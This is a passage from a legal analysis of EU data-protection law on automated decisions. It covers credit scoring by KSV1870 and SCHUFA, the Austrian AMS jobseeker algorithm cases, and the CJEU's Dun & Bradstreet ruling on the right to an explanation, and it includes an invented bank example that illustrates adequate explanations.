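The Austrian data protection authority had less trouble with proof because it could investigate. In September 2025 it decided a complaint that the privacy organisation noyb had initiated against the credit agency KSV1870. A consumer had applied online for a contract with Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier that used a KSV1870 score called the RiskIndicator. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute.

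The authority reconstructed how the supplier had processed the application and found no human involvement in the rejection. The score had been a decisive criterion, so KSV1870 had made an automated decision by producing and transmitting it. None of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applied, because KSV1870 had no contract with the complainant, no law authorised its scoring for this purpose, and he had not given explicit consent. The authority therefore barred KSV1870 from processing his data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless he consents.

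Unsere Wasserkraft did better. The authority treated its rejection as an automated decision too, but accepted that automation was necessary for entering into or performing a contract in this setting. It reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little about the automated decision and its logic, and found that the agency had also breached its transparency duties. (The Hamburg authority fined a financial company that same month for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards.)

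The Austrian authority found two automated decisions in one transaction and tested each against the exceptions separately, answering a question the CJEU had left open. It also read the contract exception as Hoffmann had, so an agency cannot rely on its customer's contract with the consumer.

Unsere Wasserkraft may let software decide, but KSV1870 may not provide the score on which the software relied. The supplier could ask applicants to consent to KSV1870's scoring, although it is doubtful here too whether such consent is free. It could also use its own data, but it has none on new customers, or it could ask for a deposit. If it kept using the agency's scores, it would face the question, which PayTechLaw raises about German banks, of whether a business may use a score that someone else calculated unlawfully. Most legal writers think that the agency's breach does not automatically make the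 recipient's use of the score unlawful, provided the recipient has its own legal basis. PayTechLaw makes an exception for a recipient that knows the score is unlawful, and after such an order a supplier could hardly claim not to know this about the complainant's score.

The authority's generous view of necessity is also open to doubt. Energy suppliers signed up customers before they could reject applicants within a minute, and an electricity contract rarely has to start the same day. An Austrian court referred the question of necessity to the CJEU in a different case.

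### The order accepted, the invoice refused

The consumer association Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI) sued Universal Versand, an Austrian mail-order company in the Otto group, over its credit checks. Austria's highest civil court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, referred the dispute to the CJEU by an order of 13 August 2025 (Case C-568/25).

Universal receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, worth €650 on average. Customers want to pay for about 60% of them on invoice and 31% in instalments, so Universal delivers first and bears the risk. When a new customer chooses either method, software sends her details to a credit agency. If the agency has no record of her, Universal refuses to deliver on credit. Otherwise, the rating comes back as green, yellow or red. Universal grants credit if the rating is green and refuses it if the rating is red. If it is yellow, an employee consults the database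 and decides. A customer with a red rating can still order if she pays by credit card or PayPal.

Universal's privacy notice also describes an internal rating based on data such as address, age, product type and how the customer ordered. It gives the example that people who pay for email are statistically less likely to default than those with a free account.

The first question for the CJEU is whether this refusal has legal effects or affects the customer "similarly significantly". Both lower courts found for Universal, and the appeal court saw no significant effect as long as the customer still had reasonable ways to pay. The Oberster Gerichtshof is inclined to agree but was unsure how this view fits with the SCHUFA ruling. VKI argues that refusing instalments has effects comparable to refusing a loan.

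VKI has the better argument on instalments. If Universal refuses them to a customer who needs a €650 washing machine and can afford €55 a month, she has been refused credit, and the offer to take the whole sum through PayPal does not help her. Someone who could pay by card today loses some convenience when Universal refuses an invoice. The Court could therefore distinguish between the two methods of payment, or ask what the refusal means for the particular customer. Looking at the particular customer would be fairer to people without savings but difficult to apply in advance, since a shop does not know why someone prefers to pay later. Under Nuremberg's test, Universal would probably win outright, because the customer can still get the goods.

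If the effect is significant, Universal must rely on contractual necessity. The Austrian judges asked whether this means that the decision must be necessary or that automating it must be. The text refers only to the decision, but the judges think that automation itself has to be necessary. They would therefore ask whether people could do the work with reasonable effort. Universal points to its order volume and to customers who expect an immediate answer. VKI replies that a company of this size should hire enough staff.

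About 90% of the orders, or 45,000 to 54,000 a month, involve payment by invoice or instalments. If an employee spent an assumed five minutes on each, the checks would take 3,750 to 4,500 hours a month, the work of about 25 to 30 full-time staff. That would be a considerable cost, but hardly an impossible one for a company with monthly orders of more than €30 million. The actual workload would be lower, because nobody would need to review the orders that the software accepts, and Universal already has people for the yellow ones. Universal's stronger argument is that customers expect an instant answer. Even so, software could accept good risks immediately and leave refusals to a person, much as the Commission had suggested to banks in 1992.

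The Oberster Gerichtshof also thinks that the data must be objectively suitable for predicting default, and it asked who has to prove this. It particularly doubted Universal's practice of turning down customers unknown to an agency, because the lack of a record is no evidence that someone will not pay, and the company could first rate her from the details in her order. The case file did not show exactly which data Universal used to rate known customers. This gap helps Universal if VKI bears the burden of proof, but if the company bears it, its exception may fail for lack of evidence. The court suspended its proceedings until the CJEU answers, as CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules* explains.

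### SCHUFA's new score and Germany's new paragraph

On 17 March 2026, before the courts had finished, SCHUFA introduced a score that uses 12 published criteria instead of about 250, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The score runs from 0 to 999 points, and people can look up their data in a free account and work out their total. Someone with no record of payment problems receives 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a bad debt receives 100, rising to 152 after two years. SCHUFA calculates no score while such a debt remains unresolved. Credit enquiries within 28 days now count as one, so people no longer lose points for comparing offers.

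*Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) lists the CJEU's case law and the German draft legislation among the reasons for the change. This seems more accurate than SCHUFA's presentation of the change as voluntary. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, and by March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry-specific scores had switched.

A clear formula resolves part of the dispute over information. An applicant who knows that she lost 112 points because of an old phone bill can check the entry and contest it, but she still does not know where her bank sets the cut-off or whether it considered anything else. SCHUFA also still needs an exception to the ban in Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on even a transparent score.

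The German legislature has tried to provide a legal basis for credit scoring. Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act covered only the use of scores, but a new paragraph 37a, in force since 20 November 2026, is meant to authorise their calculation under Article 22(2)(b). The governing parties attached it to the bill implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. The industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the aim but told legislators in February that the draft would not achieve legal certainty, and it objected to an outright ban on using address data. Universal's privacy notice shows why companies value such data. It states that a customer's place of residence, combined with the type of product, can raise the customer's predicted risk of default. Legislators might distrust address data because it can count against people who pay every bill on time.

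If paragraph 37a satisfies the conditions that the CJEU set for paragraph 31, SCHUFA can lawfully produce decisive scores, and claims to stop it from scoring will become much harder to win. The BGH's presumption would still be useful. A decision made lawful by an exception under Article 22(2) remains automated, so the person can still ask for meaningful information about its logic.

### A right to a human reviewer that does not depend on "solely"

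The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, places duties on lenders, and member states have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can demand human intervention from the lender. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and its decision on the loan. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has these rights.

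The word "solely" does not appear in this right, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a clerk approve each refusal, and the applicant does not have to prove how strongly anyone relied on a score. For ordinary loans, this removes the issue that divided the German courts. But Article 18 only lets applicants request a review. It does not ban automated refusals, so the bank may go on refusing people by software and review only the cases of those who complain. As PayTechLaw points out, it also leaves open how much weight a lender may give to a score compared with income or assets. A reviewer who applies the same cut-off will reach the same result.

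The directive may also cover some of Universal Versand's customers, whatever the CJEU decides about Article 22, because the new rules apply to many forms of instalment purchase and deferred payment. It does not cover the man in Bremen who could not rent a home or the consumer whom Unsere Wasserkraft turned away, since neither had applied for credit, so both still depend on the GDPR.

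## The Austrian jobseeker score: a caseworker who may overrule the machine

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to both produce a score and act on it, whereas in the credit cases one company produced the score and another acted on it. The AMS's software would estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work, and an adviser would then talk to the person and decide what support to offer. The AMS began developing the software, called the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), in 2016 and wanted every adviser to use it from 1 January 2021. The data protection authority banned it before then, and litigation over the ban continued until September 2025. Advisers could always overrule the score, so the courts had to decide whether that power was enough to keep AMAS outside Article 22.

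### What the software calculated

AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set future period. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed the data AMAS used: age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case at the AMS. The calculation did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

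The categories were coarse. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions need to know, lists three age bands (under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over) and three citizenship groups (Austria, the rest of the EU, and elsewhere). Education also had three levels, and the highest included both a school-leaving certificate and a doctorate. The model also used two occupational groups and five types of regional labour market. Without work history, it could distinguish only 1,620 kinds of people.

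Care duties counted only for women. The model could score a mother and a father of the same age, training and career differently because of her sex and her care duties, even if the father did all the caring. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes AMS head Johannes Kopf as saying that the method was regression. A regression gives each characteristic a weight, estimated from what happened to earlier jobseekers, and combines the weights into a probability. If employers had been reluctant to hire a certain group, the model would predict lower chances for its members, whatever the employers' reasons.

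The score placed each person in one of three groups. The AMS expected people with high chances to find work quickly and planned to give them less support. People with medium chances would get the most support, with access to the full range of services. The AMS would refer people with low chances to another facility, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a report in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, adds that people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training.

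A lower score could therefore help or harm a jobseeker. *On the Impact of Explanations* notes that the model's biases would in theory bring more support to already disadvantaged people, but cites a warning that the effect could differ in practice. A woman whose sex moves her from the high group to the medium one gets more support, while a woman moved from medium to low loses access to the expensive courses.

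### The ban and the first reversal

The data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative in March 2020. In August 2020, it prohibited the AMS from processing data with AMAS as of 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof dates the decision to 16 August, and VOL.AT to 19 August.

The authority thought that no law permitted this profiling and that AMAS also breached Article 22. It accepted that the AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But it thought the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside it could check whether staff followed them. The authority could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone, and argued that shorter appointments would encourage them to adopt it routinely.

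On 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court (*Bundesverwaltungsgericht*, BVwG) annulled the ban (W256 2235360-1/5E). It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. It held that the guidelines did bind AMS staff. They required an adviser to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The AMS had also trained its advisers not to accept the result without question.

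The court declined to consider the argument that short appointments would leave advisers too little time to use the system properly. In its view, whether the AMS ensured proper use was a separate issue from whether the system was lawful. It therefore upheld AMAS based on what advisers were supposed to do.

### The SCHUFA test within one organisation

The authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the CJEU to decide the SCHUFA case and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023 (Ro 2021/04/0010). It set aside the BVwG's judgment and held that, under the CJEU's "draws strongly" test, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the score decisively determines a jobseeker's group and so has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

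The adviser's final say could not prevent this, because the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. The court reasoned that the guidelines and training might show that advisers would not rely *exclusively* on the score, but that the score could still be decisive. An adviser might consider other facts about every jobseeker and still nearly always keep the group assigned by the software.

The AMS both calculates the score and decides on the jobseeker's support, so she does not face the gap in explanations that worried the CJEU. The Austrian judges applied the test anyway and did not discuss the difference. They were concerned that an organisation could escape Article 22 by formally separating the calculation from the decision it shapes. This concern applies at least as strongly within a single organisation, where the employer trains the adviser, sets the length of appointments and can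 see each correction the adviser makes. The same reasoning would cover a bank that computes its own credit scores and leaves refusals to its clerks.

The court could not decide whether AMAS met the test, because the BVwG had not established how advisers would use the score, which other factors they would consider or how much those factors would count. The court sent the case back for an oral hearing on these points.

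It also did not settle whether assignment to a group affects a jobseeker significantly. Austrian law gives nobody a right to a particular support plan or training course, so being placed in a different group hardly changes her legal position. But exclusion from an expensive course that would qualify her for skilled work could affect her income for years. This depends on how many people in the low group would otherwise have got such a course.

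### A legal basis for the score and another for the decision

A public body needs a legal basis to process personal data even if Article 22 does not apply. Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR permits processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest, if the task has a basis in EU or national law. AMAS also used health data, for which Article 9(2)(g) requires a *substantial* public interest and a law with specific safeguards.

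The authority wanted a law that expressly mentioned profiling, because a score gives the AMS new information about a person. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed, holding that the law must clearly describe the public task but need not describe each way of processing data for it. Austria's Labour Market Service Act sets out the AMS's tasks and lists the data it may use, and jobseekers could foresee that the AMS would use these data to assess their prospects. The court also found the safeguards adequate, including a duty of confidentiality for staff and a ban on disclosing health data to employers.

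Austria's Data Protection Act has a stricter rule, under which state authorities need explicit statutory authorisation to interfere with the right to data protection. The court held that this rule applies only when they exercise official powers. The AMS does this when it decides on unemployment benefit, to which people have a legal claim. But the court classed advice and support plans as services under private law, partly because jobseekers have no claim to any particular measure, so the stricter rule does not cover the use of their data for these services. The regional office can still impose a plan if it cannot agree one with the jobseeker.

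The AMS thus had a legal basis for calculating the score, but not for making automated decisions based on it. The court found no provision in the Labour Market Service Act that authorised such decisions with the safeguards that Article 22(2)(b) requires, and the exceptions for contract and consent were not at issue. It left open whether another legal instrument might qualify, since the GDPR does not always require an act of parliament. Austrian law offered little other guidance because, as Zußner (2026) points out in *Austria*, it has no general definition of an automated administrative decision.

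Because AMAS used health data, an automated decision would also have had to satisfy Article 22(4). The AMS's easiest way to win was therefore to show that its advisers actually made the decisions.

### The second judgment for the AMS

It succeeded on 1 September 2025, when the BVwG annulled the ban again (W256 2235360-1/36E). This time the court looked more closely at how the AMS had designed the advisers' role. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers always had to interview the jobseeker before assessing her chances. The AMS had trained them to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications. If their assessment differed from the score, they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from it.

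The AMS had also built safeguards into the system. Advisers could see an explanation of why the software had put someone in a particular group and ask a colleague responsible for AMAS to check a doubtful result. The software could not later overwrite an adviser's correction. The AMS tracked corrections so that it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the score. Each office also had an ombudsperson for complaints.

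These findings are a better answer to the Supreme Administrative Court than the guidelines and training alone were. An adviser who knows only the score can make little use of a right to correct it, but an interview can bring out facts the model didn't have. For instance, if debts are the main thing keeping a woman out of work, her adviser has a reason to depart from the score. An explanation of the score also helps an adviser notice when it rests on a mistake.

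It is less clear whether advisers would have used these powers. The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without exercising their own discretion. The BVwG replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions and the controls. This comes close to making the authority prove what would have happened in thousands of appointments. But the CJEU had stressed in the SCHUFA ruling, in a passage the Supreme Administrative Court had quoted, that controllers must be able to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR's principles.

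The BVwG's position is easier to defend because the authority had banned AMAS before its nationwide launch, so the court had to judge a plan. If lawful design were never enough, an authority could stop any scoring system in advance by predicting that advisers would follow the score blindly. An authority can also investigate again once a system is running and order changes if advisers do follow it blindly.

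The judgment came too late for the AMS. According to Kopf, the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. The deletion came before the BVwG first ruled in its favour that December. Kopf said that the AMS would not revive the system and that the task would probably be done with AI today. "Continued use" is therefore only hypothetical, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) sees the judgment as supporting it. The BVwG did not allow an ordinary appeal, so the authority could only seek an extraordinary one.

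### What an override rate can show

A pilot of AMAS began at the end of 2018, so there must once have been some evidence of how advisers behaved. PPC Land's account of the judgment describes how corrections were monitored but gives no figure for how often advisers made them. Any records from the pilot were presumably among the data the AMS deleted.

Such a figure would have been useful but easy to misread, because a low override rate can mean that advisers rubber-stamp the scores or that they would have reached the same decisions without them. Suppose advisers see the scores of 1,000 jobseekers and change the group in 30 cases, an override rate of 3%. If other advisers assess 1,000 similar people without seeing any scores and choose the same group as the software in 970 cases, the score has probably changed very little.

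If the advisers who cannot see the scores agree with the software in only 800 cases, they disagree with it in 200, compared with 30 (the same 3%) for advisers who can see the scores. Seeing the score has then apparently changed the outcome for about 170 people, or roughly one in six, even though every adviser was free to overrule it. An employment service could run this test during a pilot by having some advisers record their own assessment before they see the score.

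The direction of the corrections matters too. If an adviser overrides 30% of scores but only moves people between the high and medium groups, the software still determines who ends up in the low group and loses access to expensive training. Comparing advisers who see similar jobseekers would also help. If one changes 15% of the group assignments and another changes none, the second may just be confirming the software's score. Appointments that last only a few minutes could help confirm this.

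Neither Austrian court set a minimum override rate, and a fixed minimum would be a poor test. It would penalise an office whose model is accurate and rarely needs correcting, and advisers could meet it by changing a few scores at random. An office-wide rate also cannot settle an individual complaint. Even if an office corrects a fifth of its scores after careful interviews, one of its advisers may accept a jobseeker's score without asking her anything. Because Article 22 protects individuals, she could still argue that the software decided her case.

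## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: what a person must be told

From 2016, lawyers and computer scientists argued about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision includes the reasons for an individual result. The CJEU settled much of the argument in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, decided on 27 February 2025.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

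Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told computer scientists that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input data affect the prediction, for example which features matter most and whether a loan model is less likely to approve minority applicants. They discussed the legal basis more briefly, citing the "meaningful information" required by Articles 13 and 14 and the safeguards in Article 22.

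A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contained only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. On their reading, a credit agency had to describe the kinds of data it used and what its scores were for, but did not have to explain why a particular applicant got her score.

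Their best evidence was the drafting history. The European Parliament's draft, the one with the words "solely or predominantly", would also have given people a binding right to an explanation of the decision. In the final text, that explanation appears only in recital 71. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to inform people before it decides anything, when nobody can yet explain the result, and that Article 15 uses the same words. But a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision. They conceded that the wording alone left room for doubt, and therefore relied on practice under the 1995 Directive, when most national laws and authorities had asked for only general information.

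Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought that Goodman and Flaxman had said little about what the right involved and that Wachter and colleagues had overreacted. They argued that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation. It has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and should be judged by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to contest it or to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They opposed more rigid rules, such as a duty to list the main factors, because some models might need a different kind of explanation.

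Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that such a right would help people much even if it existed. They feared a "transparency fallacy" and thought that the explanations computer scientists were developing might not be what the law meant by an explanation. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and the duty to build privacy into a system's design. A follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), called the relevant provisions a "strange mishmash of texts" that might mean different things in different countries.

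### The German ruling that kept SCHUFA's formula secret

In an earlier German case, decided on 28 January 2014, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on a claim by a woman whose car finance had at first fallen through because the credit agency SCHUFA supplied incorrect information about her. SCHUFA had since sent her a credit report and an overview of the data behind her score, but she wanted to know how it had used the data. The BGH held that SCHUFA had to disclose the data but not the weight of each characteristic or the groups with which it had compared her. According to *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release in which Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner criticised the result, the court reasoned that the legislature had wanted to protect the agencies' trade secrets, especially the score formula. In the same release, the head of the state's consumer association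 objected to secrecy in credit assessment.

The ruling dealt less with automated decisions than its later influence suggests. As Wachter and colleagues noted, the BGH found that a person had made the lending decision and that the score had only helped to prepare it. The judges therefore did not consider how much of the logic SCHUFA would have to disclose after an automated decision. Since the CJEU's 2023 ruling, courts can no longer avoid the question on this ground, at least where a lender draws strongly on the score.

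In the meantime, the credit agencies could rely on a judgment from Germany's highest civil court, the BGH. According to a later bill in the Bundestag, the agencies released only summarised data that people could not interpret, and the BGH had allowed them to keep the weights and comparison groups secret. Blasek found that SCHUFA's answers to access requests still named its statistical method, logistic regression, but did not give the weights of individual pieces of information.

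### An order that nobody enforced

CK, the customer in Case C-203/22, wanted to sign or extend a mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), formerly Bisnode, indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

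On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The 2019 judgment became final, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing it rejected CK's application, finding that D&B had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

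That court appointed an expert to establish what D&B had to tell CK. The expert said D&B should disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that CK could check the information.

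The court had good reason to want such a check. The information D&B had given CK, including a score, suggested she was a very good credit risk, but the profile behind the refusal apparently showed her as unable to pay €10 a month. A right to information is of little use to a customer if a company can send her one score and use another without anyone comparing the two.

The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. It answered the questions five years and four months after the judgment that CK was trying to enforce.

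### What the controller has to explain

The CJEU began by comparing the language versions of the GDPR. The information has to be "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". The Court combined these readings and held that a controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to obtain a particular result.

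The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) lets a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court used recital 71 as an aid to interpretation and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. On the main point, the ruling went against the position of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, and its reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The judges did not discuss the drafting history, which remains the strongest argument against their reading.

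Under paragraph 59, a controller does not comply merely by sending "a complex mathematical formula" or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the Vienna expert's list would therefore not have worked as an explanation for CK, although a court might still need it to check an explanation. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, and the controller must explain its calculations even if they are complicated.

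In paragraph 62, the CJEU wrote that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU did not require this kind of explanation or say that it would always be enough. Computer scientists call it a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed it for automated decisions in general in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. They favoured the method partly because a controller can use it without revealing how its model works internally.

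A single statement of this kind can be accurate but omit most of the data the model used. The applicant above, for example, does not learn whether her address also counted against her. A controller that relies on paragraph 62 would be wise to list the data it used as well, given what paragraph 61 requires.

The Court also said that CK was entitled to a copy of the profile D&B actually produced for the phone operator, if D&B had never given it to her. D&B had to explain why that profile differed from the score it had disclosed to her. Under the judgment, CK can check the personal data that went into the assessment herself, but she needs a court or regulator to examine the system to find out whether D&B described its real procedure.

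### Who decides what is a secret

The CJEU held that if a company believes a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court could receive the expert's list of other customers' scores in this way, without CK reading it.

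Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because a member state may not decide in advance the result of a balancing exercise that EU law requires case by case. It had said the same about Germany's paragraph 31 in the SCHUFA ruling. According to Wachter and colleagues, Austria's former Data Protection Commission had already suggested in 2007 that the criteria and their weights might be open to disclosure, subject to a case-by-case assessment of trade secrets.

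Companies can thus no longer decide for themselves what to withhold as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did when it answered OQ in 2018. Platforms had also relied on trade secrecy, as Uber and Ola did against their drivers in the Amsterdam courts. In practice, though, a company that gives a vague answer and withholds its formula will not face a regulator or judge until someone complains.

The BGH's 2014 result could survive in part. A court might look at SCHUFA's weights, decide that competitors would benefit from seeing them, and find another way to explain the score to the claimant. But after an automated decision, it can't treat the weights as secret without considering her interest in seeing them. Legislators face the same limit, so any law that restricts access to protect trade secrets now has to allow each case to be assessed individually. *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich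 verankern*, by Germany's consumer federation vzbv, opposed a draft amendment that would restrict access further, arguing that existing law already protected trade secrets adequately.

### One refusal, three answers

An invented example shows the difference between a formula, a boilerplate answer and an adequate explanation. Beispielbank, the fictional lender from the discussion of refusal rates, now computes its own scores and lets software refuse loans. A woman applies for €5,000. She earns €2,100 a month after tax, has been in her job for one year and is paying off three instalment plans. Her only unpaid debt on file is a €180 phone bill.

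The bank's model adds up these facts with fixed weights:

z = 1.0 + 0.8 × income in thousands of euros + 0.3 × years in the job − 1.1 × unpaid debts − 0.2 × instalment plans

For her, z = 1.0 + 1.68 + 0.3 − 1.1 − 0.6 = 1.28. The model converts this into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 78%. The bank requires 90%, so the software rejects her application, and she asks why.

| Answer | What the bank writes | What she can do with it |
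|---|---|---|
| Formula | p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)); z = 1.0 + 0.8a + 0.3b − 1.1c − 0.2d; minimum p = 0.90 | Very little, since she does not know what the letters stand for or which values the bank used |
| Boilerplate | We use a recognised statistical method that considers your finances and payment history. Your score was too low. | Nothing, because every rejected applicant could get the same letter |
| Adequate explanation | Our software estimated a 78% chance that you would repay; we require 90%. It used your income (€2,100), time in your job (one year), three instalment plans and one unpaid debt (a €180 phone bill). Without the debt, the estimate would have been 92% and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if you earned €3,250. Paying off all your instalment plans would have raised the estimate only to 87%. | Check the four facts, contest the debt if it is wrong, and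 avoid paying off the instalment plans in the hope of a different answer |

If the phone bill was her former flatmate's, the adequate explanation lets her send proof to the bank and ask a person to reconsider. With either of the other explanations, she might never discover that the bill mattered.

This formula is short enough that a patient applicant who knew what each symbol meant could work all this out from it. But the formula would not help most people, and real models have many more inputs. The bank's interest in secrecy is also a limited obstacle, because the bank can leave out the percentages and say only which changes would have altered the result. If it included them, someone who knows that it uses logistic regression could use the 78% and the 92% to estimate the weight of an unpaid debt, and a competitor with enough such letters could reconstruct the model.

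### When the model is harder to explain

When a model has four inputs and fixed weights, the controller can explain its result directly from the calculation. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) distinguishes such interpretable models from "black boxes" such as large neural networks, whose many layers of calculations even specialists find hard to follow. A controller that uses a black box needs a separate method to explain it.

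One popular method, LIME, builds a simple model that approximates the complex one for cases close to the applicant's. The bank can then tell her which inputs mattered most in the simple model. This fits poorly with the CJEU's standard, which requires an explanation of the principles *actually* applied. If the approximation is poor, the bank may give her a clear and plausible reason that had little to do with her refusal.

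Counterfactuals avoid this problem, since the bank can change an input, run the real model again and see the result. But the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of inputs. In a model with 250 inputs, about as many criteria as SCHUFA's older scores used, the bank could change any one of the 250 or any of 31,125 pairs. A computer can search through these, but somebody has to choose which ones to tell the applicant about. Wachter and colleagues suggested looking for the smallest change that would reverse the result, and often giving several alternatives, because the smallest may be no use to her if, for example, it requires her to be five years younger. Inputs also do not always change separately. She might get a higher income only by starting a new job, and would then lose the points for long employment.

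A controller can also choose the counterfactuals that suit it. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have led to approval, the bank may prefer to mention only the income. The explanation would be true and useful, but the applicant would miss the fact most relevant to a discrimination claim. This is another reason to require a list of the data alongside the counterfactual, although a list of 250 inputs would not be concise.

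Górski's main objection goes further. An applicant may learn that her age contributed 40% towards a rejection, yet still not know why the lender thinks it may count her age at all. He argues that the right to explanation should include a legal justification of the decision as well as a technical account of the model. The CJEU did not go that far. Its judgment requires D&B to explain how it reached CK's result, so that she can argue about whether the reasons are good ones. (The EU's AI Act contains a further right to explanation for some high-risk AI systems.)

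Some models may be impossible to explain both accurately and simply. Selbst and Powles had already accepted in 2017 that a controller cannot lawfully use such a model for these decisions without changing it. Paragraph 61 supports this, since it makes no exception for complexity. The restriction seems tolerable for ordinary consumer loans, because Beispielbank could use a simpler model, as SCHUFA did for its new score, and perhaps lose a little accuracy.

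### Fines for refusing without reasons

Regulators had begun to enforce these duties before the CJEU defined them. On 31 May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for not being transparent about an automated decision on a credit card application, according to the *Germany* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, announced a larger fine, of €492,000, on 30 September 2025. A financial company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company did not give these customers enough information when they asked for reasons. Fuchs said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way people can understand.

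The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures. The fine still made up nearly two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines that the authority imposed that year, but it was less than 2.5% of €20 million, the lowest maximum the law sets for breaches of this kind. A large lender could probably treat such a fine as a business expense, but fixing its letters would cost less than paying repeated fines.

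An authority can also order an explanation. In the case of the energy contract refused within a minute, the Austrian authority required both the credit agency KSV1870 and the supplier to explain their decisions comprehensibly, according to noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025). CK had obtained a similar order before October 2019, but the value of such an order depends on whether somebody enforces it. If the court in Dresden finds that SCHUFA owes its four claimants a fuller explanation, simply handing over its formula will not be enough under paragraph 59.

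## Italy's orders against the delivery platforms Foodinho and Deliveroo

A data protection authority can order a company to change how it treats people through its software, as well as to explain the software. In 2021, Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), fined two food delivery platforms and gave each a list of changes to make. It fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, €2.6 million on 10 June, and Deliveroo Italy €2.5 million on 22 July. The automated decisions in these cases determined which riders could work at which hours and who received which order.

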